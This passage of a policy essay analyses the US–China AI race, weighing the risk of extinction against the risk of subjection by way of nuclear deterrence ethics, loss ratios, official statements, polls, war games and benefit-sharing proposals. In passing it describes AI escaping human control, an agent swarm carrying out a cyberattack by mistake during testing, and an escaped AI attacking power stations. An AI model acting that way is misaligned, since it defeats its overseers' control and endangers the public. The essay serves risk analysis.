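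Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) defends threatening nuclear retaliation. Kavka imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack, or against nuclear blackmail leading to world domination, is a threat to retaliate. The nation has to mean it, because spies would probably discover a bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would clearly be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout and dust might wipe out humanity. Kavka concludes that it could still be right to form the intention to retaliate, since this would very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would be harmed.

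This breaks what Kavka calls the wrongful intentions principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what you know is wrong. The principle usually works because the main effect of an intention is the act that follows from it. But a deterrent intention mainly affects somebody else, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. The philosopher David Lewis reached the same conclusion in *Devil's Bargains*.

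James Sterba objected that a robber who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money does wrong even if the threat works and nobody gets hurt. Kavka answers that the robber isn't preventing an injustice. Suppose you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an operation to save his child. Then his threat is not obviously wrong. Lackey's objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a threat of nuclear retaliation is justified only if it is nearly certain to succeed, because the threatened act is so terrible. Kavka replies that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible the attack it is meant to deter would be. If so, the ranking of outcomes matters after all, because a government that could cause extinction by retaliating needs to know how much worse extinction is than what it hopes to deter.

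Kavka also argues that a good and rational leader could not sincerely intend to retaliate, because they would know that the reasons against retaliating were conclusive. To make the threat convincing, the leader would have to become less good or less rational.

The corresponding threat in an AI race is to resume racing if the other side breaks an agreement to pause. In Gan's model, this threat doesn't work when made by a state that dreads disaster, but a government that seemed to believe "better dead than red" would be harder to cheat. Kavka's argument, however, covers only threats that have not been carried out. A missile can deter an attack without being launched, although McMahan rightly lists false alarms among the dangers of keeping it ready. A state that races to prove its resolve is already risking disaster. A president who repeats the slogan to impress Beijing may also convince officials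 in Washington, who would then push for a race even if Beijing kept its word.

### A small chance of extinction or a large chance of subjection

In a 1980 article, Kavka compared nuclear deterrence with unilateral disarmament as a choice between two gambles. Deterrence carried a smaller risk of the worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a larger risk of the lesser one, domination by the rival. He defended deterrence without claiming that it was better to be dead than red.

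He argued that nobody had reliable figures for the probabilities or for how bad the outcomes would be, so governments could not calculate expected values. They could only say which outcome was worse and which was more likely. He also rejected the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, which ignores how likely that outcome is. He instead proposed the disaster avoidance principle, under which someone who can only rank the disasters and their probabilities should choose the option most likely to avoid disaster altogether.

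Suppose standing firm carries a 10% risk of extinction and no risk of subjection, while giving way carries a 60% risk of subjection and no risk of extinction. Under Kavka's principle, the state should stand firm, because that gives it a 90% chance of escaping both disasters instead of 40%.

Lackey's approach was to estimate the harm and multiply. In a 1982 article, he argued that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence was therefore worth having only if it made war more than 15 times less likely, and he did not believe it did. Lackey was comparing two nuclear wars rather than war with subjection, but his method applies to the example too. Count subjection as a loss of 1 and escaping both disasters as zero:

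| How many times as bad as subjection extinction is | Expected loss from standing firm | Expected loss from giving way | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Standing firm |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Equal |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Giving way |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6 | Giving way |

If standing firm carries a 10% risk of extinction but avoids a 60% risk of subjection, it is the worse gamble only when extinction is more than six times as bad as subjection. This threshold corresponds to a loss ratio of 5 if escaping both disasters is treated as victory. So a person can firmly believe that it is better to be red than dead and still consistently choose to stand firm.

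Whether extinction would be six times as bad as Chinese rule depends on the harshness and length of that rule. Suppose China ruled everyone outside its borders, about 6.9 billion people, and took away half the value of each of their lives. Extinction would take everything from all 8.3 billion people, which is only about 2.4 times as much. If the rule took away a fifth of the value of each life, extinction would be about six times as bad. Counting later generations can change the result. If the rule took away half but lasted for only one generation out of a hundred that would otherwise live, extinction would be about 240 times as bad, and refusing to submit would look reckless. If the rule never ended, the figure would fall back to 2.4. These figures are crude, but they show that how long the regime lasts can matter far more than how harsh it is.

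McMahan has two objections to Kavka's principle. First, real policies carry some risk of both disasters, so comparing the likelihood of war under one policy with that of domination under the other may not show which policy has the lower total risk. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% risk of war and a 5% risk of domination, while disarmament carries risks of 1% and 12%. War under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but disarmament has the better chance of avoiding both, with a total risk of 13% against 15%. Second, McMahan points out Kavka's own concession that if nuclear war is very likely, ending up with the lesser disaster matters more than hoping to avoid both.

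Both objections apply to AI, and there is another. In a race that somebody is bound to win, a state can avoid both defeat and disaster only by winning. A state that followed Kavka's principle would therefore do whatever made victory most likely, even if this made disaster far more likely than defeat. It would behave as if it considered the two equally bad. Kavka meant his principle for cases with a good chance of avoiding both outcomes, and a close race for superintelligence may not be one of them.

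McMahan's own rule is that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely by a similar amount. This is sensible but doesn't help with the example, where giving way lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and raises the risk of submission by 60. Because those amounts are so different, a government has to estimate, at least roughly, how many times worse extinction would be.

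### Permanent dystopia

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both put permanent tyranny in the same category as human extinction. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) lists a repressive totalitarian world regime among the ways humanity could lose its future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. He divides such dystopias into those that a few people force on the rest, those that nobody wants, and those that people mistakenly want.

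Extinction and lasting submission can both count as existential catastrophes without being equally bad. A world in which billions of people led dull, obedient, moderately happy lives for a million years would have lost most of its potential, but it would still be much better than a dead one. The category still affects decisions through Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Maxipok is close to Kavka's principle, but with a stricter test of what counts as a disaster.

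In the example above, maxipok favours giving way if subjection would certainly be temporary, because it would then not be an existential catastrophe, and standing firm if it would certainly be permanent. The break-even point is a one-in-six chance that the subjection is permanent, since a sixth of 60% is 10%. Hook and Russell disagreed largely about this probability. Advanced AI makes Hook's fears more plausible than they were in 1962, for the reasons in the last section, although no regime has yet shown that it can last for ever.

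### When survival could be worse

Subjection would be worse than extinction only if life under it were worse than no life at all, for enough people and for long enough to outweigh the good lives that remained. People would also have to be unable to escape it, either by overthrowing the regime or by dying.

Most tyrannies have been nowhere near this bad. McMahan observes that most people in the Soviet bloc found their lives worth living, and their children lived to see the regimes fall. Even the worst places are hard to judge from outside. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that suicide was rare there, but one of his explanations was that prisoners were too busy staying alive to think about it, so its rarity doesn't show that they found life in the camp worth living. Many survivors were later glad to have survived, which was possible only because the camp came to an end.

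A superintelligence could remove that ending by keeping people alive against their will, and it could perhaps create digital minds that could suffer in enormous numbers. Philosophers call the danger of suffering on this scale an "s-risk". If a victor used its AI to build something like the eternal hell that a minority of respondents endorsed in the survey described earlier, Russell's reason for choosing survival would fail, because there would be no better future to wait for.

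Whether defeat is worse than extinction depends on how likely such a hell is and how bad it would be. If extinction scores 0, a tolerable foreign rule 60 and a permanent hell −1,000, defeat is worse than extinction when the chance of hell is more than about 5.7%. A 1% chance only lowers the value of defeat from 60 to about 49. But nobody knows the right score for hell, and at −1,000,000 even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else.

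Losing control of superintelligence could also be worse than extinction. An uncontrolled AI might keep some people alive in miserable conditions, or make minds suffer as a by-product of its work. It would be inconsistent to count the worst kind of tyranny against losing the race but ignore these outcomes. Deliberate cruelty may be more likely under a human victor, since people sometimes want their enemies to suffer, while an uncontrolled AI would more likely be indifferent to them. But a sadistic ruler with superintelligence is a danger in any country, so someone who raced to avoid one would need to be confident that their own side would never produce one.

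Few writers on AI explicitly defend "better dead than red." Even Delaney's pessimistic picture of a future under the Chinese Communist Party is far better than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, has gone furthest in the opposite direction. He argued in a March 2023 magazine article that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, because some people would survive a nuclear war.

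The slogan has more influence in a weaker form. An official can accept a double-digit chance of losing control, the sort of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, without believing that extinction is better than a rival's victory. The official only has to call that victory "the end of everything" and never compare it with extinction.

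## What governments and the public say they fear more

Some American officials talk as if nothing could be worse than a Chinese victory. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned in early September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, this implies a loss ratio of zero, at which a state would race at any risk short of certain disaster.

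Bessent had put it more mildly in a June speech to the Economic Club of New York. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he ranked China's getting ahead above both safety and job losses. But a risk can be the biggest because it is likely, even if its outcome is not the worst. As an invented example, suppose a government counts defeat as a loss of 1 and disaster as a loss of 6, which is a loss ratio of 5.

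| | Victory | Defeat | Disaster | Expected loss from defeat | Expected loss from disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state races | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The state holds back | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Defeat is the bigger risk in both rows, yet this government should hold back. Bessent's June remark therefore fits a loss ratio of 5 as well as one near zero. The best evidence of how people rank the two losses comes from choices to accept more of one danger in order to reduce the other. Speeches rarely involve such a choice, and most AI policies so far have avoided one.

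### The view from Washington

President Trump's position sounds like Bessent's, but it rests on his dismissal of the risk that AI will take over. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called their concerns "a hoax" the next day and said that robots were not going to take over the world. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

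None of this shows how bad Trump thinks a loss of control would be, because he denies that it will happen, so his loss ratio makes no difference to his decision. Someone who wanted to change his mind would have to convince him that AI could escape human control, not that this would be worse than a Chinese victory.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the same position in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's single greatest risk and thought it was a category error to imagine that AI would decide to kill people, so he didn't have to weigh extinction against Chinese dominance either.

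The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that the real threat to humanity is an American panic that hands the race to China. He relies on Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril. Brose says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more and caught up, but a country that fell behind in an intelligence recursion might never catch up.

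If Brose is right, losing the race would be permanent, which is a good reason to fear it. But the self-improvement that would make defeat worse also raises the risk of disaster, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI that improves itself to advance faster than people can supervise it. Brose proposes being as careful as humanly possible without slowing down, which works only if the necessary precautions cause no delay.

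These American hawks seldom say they would accept a high risk of extinction to avoid Chinese rule. They mostly think the risk is small or imaginary. A sincere preference for extinction over Chinese rule may be as rare among them as among writers on AI.

### The view from the AI companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears both losing the race and losing control. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. A recent incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm carried out a cyberattack by mistake during testing, helped convince him. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted the leading developers to improve their models more slowly and let outsiders assess their safety. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian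 ones.

But Amodei didn't want to give up the American lead. Linford (2026), in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*, notes that the essay also urged Washington to impede China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement supporting one, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

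Someone's position on a slowdown doesn't prove that their loss ratio is high or low. A supporter may just think that slowing down would sacrifice little. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks Chinese companies would probably slow down if American ones did.

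Suppose he is right, and slowing down would lower the United States' chance of victory by 2 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 4. Slowing down is then justified if the loss ratio is above 0.5, meaning that disaster would be more than half as bad as losing the race. A committed China hawk could have a ratio above 0.5.

Others think the American example alone would not persuade China to show restraint. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is open to a slower pace, but only if Washington makes a serious effort to secure restraint from Beijing in return. Senator Bernie Sanders went further than the companies and called for Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. He compared the companies' proposal to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff.

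### The view from Beijing

The Chinese government has expressed both fears in official documents for years. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing issued in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and forming exclusive groups of countries to obstruct others' development of AI. China's 2021 position paper on military AI urged the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

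These texts seldom name the United States, but it is the obvious target. They describe defeat partly as being shut out of the best chips and models, which America would keep for itself and its friends, and partly as military inferiority and foreign meddling in Chinese politics. Washington talks about a Chinese victory in much the same way, although Americans worry less about being denied technology because they already have it.

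The political scientist Victor Shih argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with control that it has special reason to fear an AI it cannot command. There is some sign of this fear. In September Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, argued that AI threatens Party rule, and the November *Qiushi* article described a threat to human survival.

Shih's argument gives the Party a strong reason to fear disaster, but its loss ratio may still be low. The Party leader in the earlier example, who expected to die in prison after an American victory, had a ratio of only about 0.11. Even with a 10% chance of beating the Americans, he would need a ratio of 0.35 to yield. If Chinese leaders expect to keep power after losing the race, their fear of an uncontrollable AI should make them much more cautious.

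China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay, along with other American warnings, as "fearmongering". The essay proposed that America should slow down and hold China back at the same time, which could look to Beijing like a request to accept defeat. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about whether China would accept a pause that bound both countries equally, though American hawks may take it as proof that Beijing will never slow down. In May the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun had said that the two countries needed to work together on both developing and governing AI.

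### Who gains from each warning

Nearly everyone who has spoken on this question would benefit from being believed. Hyams calls the China argument a "self-serving con" and points out that many of those who make it have money in AI. Brose's company sells AI weapons. Jensen Huang, who says the dangers of AI are overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Hyams himself sits on the board of a political fundraising group that supports AI regulation.

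David Sacks, who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back newer competitors and preserve Anthropic's early lead. He added that AI companies could face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their wish to slow down was partly self-interested.

Trump made the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that their warnings were a hoax. But people who speak against their own interests are usually more believable. If the rules would ruin the companies, as Trump says, their leaders have little selfish reason to ask for them. His complaint also conflicts with Sacks's, since the same rules can hardly both ruin and help the same company.

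Governments also have reasons to exaggerate. Bessent made his remark about China when American rhetoric was rising generally before Xi's visit, and a negotiator who seems ready to race at any risk may get better terms. Trump was less than seven weeks from midterm elections and hoped that AI would greatly boost the economy. China is behind, so it would gain if talk of human control persuaded the Americans to slow down. Bessent thinks China is willing to discuss AI only because America is ahead, and concludes that America must stay ahead.

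His tone changed after the two presidents met. In October he still criticised "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). His view of Chinese rule is unlikely to have improved in a month, so he was probably talking for effect in either September or October.

### What Washington has given up for safety

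A government's actions are better evidence of what it fears than its speeches, if those actions require a sacrifice. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export controls because there was no AI safety law to use. An administration that cared only about speed would not have held up one of the country's leading AI developers.

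However, the danger in that case was that hackers would misuse an obedient AI, not that an AI would obey no one. A couple of weeks is also not much time to give up. In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models.

Chip sales are harder to reconcile with Bessent's words. Hyams points out that the administration that warns about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to it. *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a hostile report on Bessent's June speech by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes strict controls on the most advanced chips and a rare exemption for one model, the H200. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and pay for American research. They may be right, but a government that thought nothing else would matter if China won would want to be very sure of this before selling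 China the chips.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name is slightly misleading because Trump has told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official American usage the term also covers ordinary AI.

The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it includes internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits are to be independent, and the companies promised protections against AI gaining access to systems unintentionally. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but he backed the rapid construction of data centres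 as well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing companies to estimate how much this matters. At full speed, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance would fall to about 54%. If they all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

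The 75% is a pessimistic assumption from one scenario, not an estimate, and the other figures depend on it. Still, the comparison shows why accepting audits reveals little about anyone's priorities. Audits may make AI safer and they slow development only a little, so even a government that feared losing the race as much as disaster would have no reason to refuse them. The same goes for the companies. Amodei and Altman had asked for a slowdown two weeks earlier, but their companies signed an agreement without one.

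### The Trump–Xi meeting

Trump and Xi first discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Salvador 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). Their discussion included biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Before their second meeting, in Washington on 25 September, there were reports that they might agree to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks and let American and Chinese AI companies share information.

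Trump and Xi settled for setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese side even accepted Trump's preferred name for the technology.

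Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Trump said he would leave regulation unchanged, and a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

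Yet the dialogue went ahead, and in November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments would use it to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also mentions communication about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development.

A channel like this is useful because if an AI escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese power stations, China's leaders might think the American government had ordered the attack, and a quick call could prevent a war. It would also be odd for Trump to agree to one if he thought the danger was a hoax, so he may take the danger more seriously than he admits. But neither country agreed to anything that would reduce its chance of winning the AI race. The summit showed that both want to avoid an accident, which was already fairly clear.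 It would have been more revealing if either had offered to limit its largest training runs or let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### What polls ask the public

In polls, Americans generally favour caution. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, surveyed over 3,000 American adults. About 80%, including majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. About 10% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Yet about 80% of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

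That question didn't mention China, and its reference to "data security" may have attracted people worried about their privacy rather than superintelligence. An earlier poll came closer to comparing the two losses. In the summer of 2024, YouGov asked roughly 1,000 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach.

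The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, commissioned that poll, and the wording favored its position. The poll described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A respondent whose only fear was China could therefore have chosen either answer.

Both polls also predate the alarms of September 2026. More recent American polls found strong opposition to data centres, but Guancha attributes this mainly to worries about jobs, safety, water and electricity prices. Opposing a data centre doesn't necessarily mean having a view on whether Chinese rule is better than extinction.

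A better poll would put the gamble described earlier to the public. It could ask how high the chance of an American victory would have to be for people to risk everyone's death rather than accept a certain Chinese victory. Each answer would give a loss ratio. Some people would refuse to answer, as nearly half of Gallup's British respondents did during the Berlin crisis, but the other responses would be more useful than answers to any number of questions about rules. The same question would be valuable in China, where respondents might be wary of telling a stranger what they really think of American rule.

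### What players do in war games

War games can make players choose between risking defeat in an AI race and risking loss of control, a choice that pollsters avoid. The best-documented one is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of development and decide how much to invest in capability, safety and attacks on one another. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 of these games, which they ran over four years. Races tended to make the situation unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these often came under strain, and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

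This suggests that many players feared a disaster enough to try to avoid it together, but not enough to trust one another for long. The pattern resembles the Trust situation in Roussel and colleagues' model, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. Sabotage was also common in the exercises Abecassis describes, though it is unclear whether the saboteurs were more afraid that a rival would win or that it would be careless.

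Games are weak evidence about real governments. The people who volunteer for them are often already interested in AI safety, and the organisers choose how likely a disaster is and how clearly the players can see it coming. Players may take more risks than a president would, because losing control of a superintelligence in a game does them no real harm. They may also take fewer, because they don't have to face voters after a defeat.

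### Whether fear of losing control is growing

Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, which would move states towards restraint. The concern has spread since 2023 among the people who build AI. That year Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and about 1,300 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the leading companies did not pause. By September 2026 the heads of several of those companies were calling for a slowdown.

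The public's concern has grown less steadily. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was about 50% in 2025. Garekar reports that public opinion on AI and data centres was worsening before the 2026 midterms and putting pressure on Congress, although its leaders had no firm plans. The *Qiushi* article suggests growing concern in Beijing, while Trump's public statements suggest less concern in the White House.

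Even where concern has grown, people seem to think a disaster is more likely or closer than they used to, not that it would be worse. Amodei's essay was about what a swarm of agents might be able to do within a year. Extinction is no worse a prospect now than it was in 2023, when the letter already described AI development as out of control.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, governments would have more reason to pause, both together and alone, if they came to regard a disaster as worse. If they came to think that racing was less safe, they would have more reason to pause together but less reason to pause alone. The second case is close to what the heads of the AI companies now say they want, which is to slow down together. Amodei thinks that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

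## Making defeat less costly so that states race less

A rival can change a government's loss ratio. If Washington convinced Beijing that China would be safe and prosperous after an American victory, Beijing would have less reason to race, even if its fear of a disaster did not grow. Several proposals for slowing the race rely on this effect.

Raising the value of defeat widens the gap between defeat and disaster and narrows the gap between victory and defeat, and both changes increase the loss ratio. Suppose a state scores disaster at 0, defeat at 50 and victory at 100, for a ratio of 1. Lowering the value of victory by 10 points increases the ratio to 1.25, while raising the value of defeat by 10 points increases it to 1.5. If the winner has to give 10 points to the loser, victory falls to 90, defeat rises to 60, and the ratio becomes 2.

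### What a milder defeat does to the race

Roussel and colleagues model the gap between victory and defeat as the winner's advantage, W. It depends on how hostile the two sides are, how much of the technology spills over to the loser and how quickly victory brings military superiority. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. For two equal rivals who both think a disaster would be as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 1), the loss ratio is then 1 and both race. If W falls to 0.7, the ratio rises to about 1.86, which is above the 1.6 needed for a mutual pause, even though neither side has become more afraid of AI or better at controlling it.

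| Winner's advantage (W) | Loss ratio | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | It races even if it is certain |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 48% |
| 0.33 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 9 | It pauses whatever it expects |

Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 therefore makes a mutual pause possible but fragile, since each government still has to be 85% sure that the other will pause. For a state to pause while its rival races, W would have to fall to about 0.2 or, with W at 0.7, a disaster would have to be about 5.9 times as bad as victory is good.

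Other models give similar results. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the cut from 1 to 0.7 lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.35. A leader with an effective lead of 0.2 would then raise its safety from 40% to 57%. The enmity that matters in this model is the laggard's, so the leader has a selfish reason to reassure the laggard. In the earlier example of the RAND game, making the winner give the runner-up 30 of its 100 points would lower the shared loss needed for stable restraint from 24 to 6.

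### How large the loser's share would have to be

David Tan estimates the necessary share in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He first works out how much an AGI must be worth to justify deployment when the harm to both rivals is counted. With an investment of 1 and a 0.8 chance of alignment, it must be worth at least 6.25 if a disaster harms each side by 10, and 51.25 if it harms each side by 100. But if the follower gets nothing, competing states deploy as soon as the AGI is worth 1.25, because the harm from a disaster cancels out of their decision.

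Promising the follower a share makes leading less attractive and following more so. The share that delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both sides together is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the chance of alignment, D the cost of disaster to each side and I the investment. This comes to 0.40 when disaster costs 10 and about 0.49 when it costs 100. At that share, the leader and the follower both break even at exactly the point where deployment becomes worthwhile, so the "suicide region" disappears.

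The required share stays below one half, however bad the disaster would be. With an equal split, each state would rather let the other pay for the investment, and neither would hurry. Tan accepts sharing slightly too much, because deploying late only delays the benefits, while deploying early could ruin everyone.

Smaller shares achieve little in this model. A 10% share raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to only 1.56, and a 30% share raises it to 3.13. This seems to conflict with the argument that a tiny part of an enormous economy would satisfy the loser, but Tan's model assumes that states value every extra unit of wealth equally. If wealth matters less the more of it a state has, the first few per cent provide most of the benefit and the loser could settle for much less than 40%. If most of what an AGI provides is power over other countries, the loser may need a share close to half.

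Tan also thinks sharing would help prevent the last-minute rush that inspections could provoke, because a state that expects a large share of its rival's gains has less reason to deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### The windfall clause

The most detailed plan for sharing the gains is for companies. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became unprecedentedly large, which they took to mean more than about 1% of the world's total output. In their illustrative version, the rates rise like income tax bands:

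| Annual profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth. No company had reached the 20% band when the paper was written. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

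O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause to spread wealth and help people who lost their jobs, not to stop an arms race, and it would do little for a defeated great power. If a company's profits came to half of world output, it would give away about 44% of them, more than Tan's 40%. But if the money were divided equally among everyone on Earth, China would get only about 7% of the profits and the United States less than 2%. In Tan's example, a 7% share raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to about 1.5.

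The company would sign its contract with "distributors", organisations that would receive the money and either spend it or pass it on. A distributor could sue if the company refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band partly because a company that had already made small payments would find it harder to tell a judge that it had never meant to be bound. The contract should be enforceable for as long as the company has to obey the courts. But a company that controlled a superintelligence might not have to, and if its government took over the project, that government could cancel the contract by law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other countries to be angry if a government nationalised a company that had promised to share its profits with the world, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage could put up with their anger.

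### Why rivals might sign

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues to find out when competitors would want one. They assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody has to worry about being the only one to make the sacrifice. They also introduce "donation enmity", which measures how a company feels about seeing the money go to good causes. At 0, this is as good as winning and keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A pledge multiplies the ordinary enmity between rivals by

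(1 − share pledged) / (1 − share pledged × donation enmity)

If the companies pledge half of the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, enmity falls by 44%, which lets the leader be much safer.

In the main example of Bova and colleagues, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and the weight of skill is 2. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is about 23%. If both companies pledge the whole prize to good causes, neither gains by cutting corners and the risk falls to zero. Both come out ahead as long as their donation enmity, meaning how much they dislike the prize going to those causes, is below about 0.4. This limit is higher when the race is more dangerous. By the same formulas, it rises to about 0.7 if the two companies have an enmity of 1, and to about 0.93 with five such companies. Those five should therefore prefer giving the prize to almost anyone over racing for it, since the race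 would probably end in a disaster that destroys the prize.

This suggests that governments need not pledge the prize to their rival. Beijing might loathe an American victory but tolerate a fund that neither side controlled. It is much harder to imagine a government pledging everything, which the model requires of companies that sign before they know who is ahead. If they wait until they know, a smaller pledge can be enough. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 40%, and donation enmity is 0.4. A pledge of about 71% then makes it completely safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71, even after the donation. But a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway gains nothing from a clause.

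Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible, because competitors who learn where they stand in the race would rarely want to go back to having no clause. That conclusion applies only until somebody wins. Signatories benefit from the clause because it makes the race safer, and the winner already has that benefit once the race is over. Keeping the pledged money is then pure gain for the winner, unless someone can make it pay.

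### Sharing between states

Most proposals for international benefit sharing are aimed at countries other than the main rivals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as a way to persuade countries that are behind in AI to join a safety treaty. These countries can't win the race, so their joining would do little to slow it unless they supplied chips or chipmaking machines.

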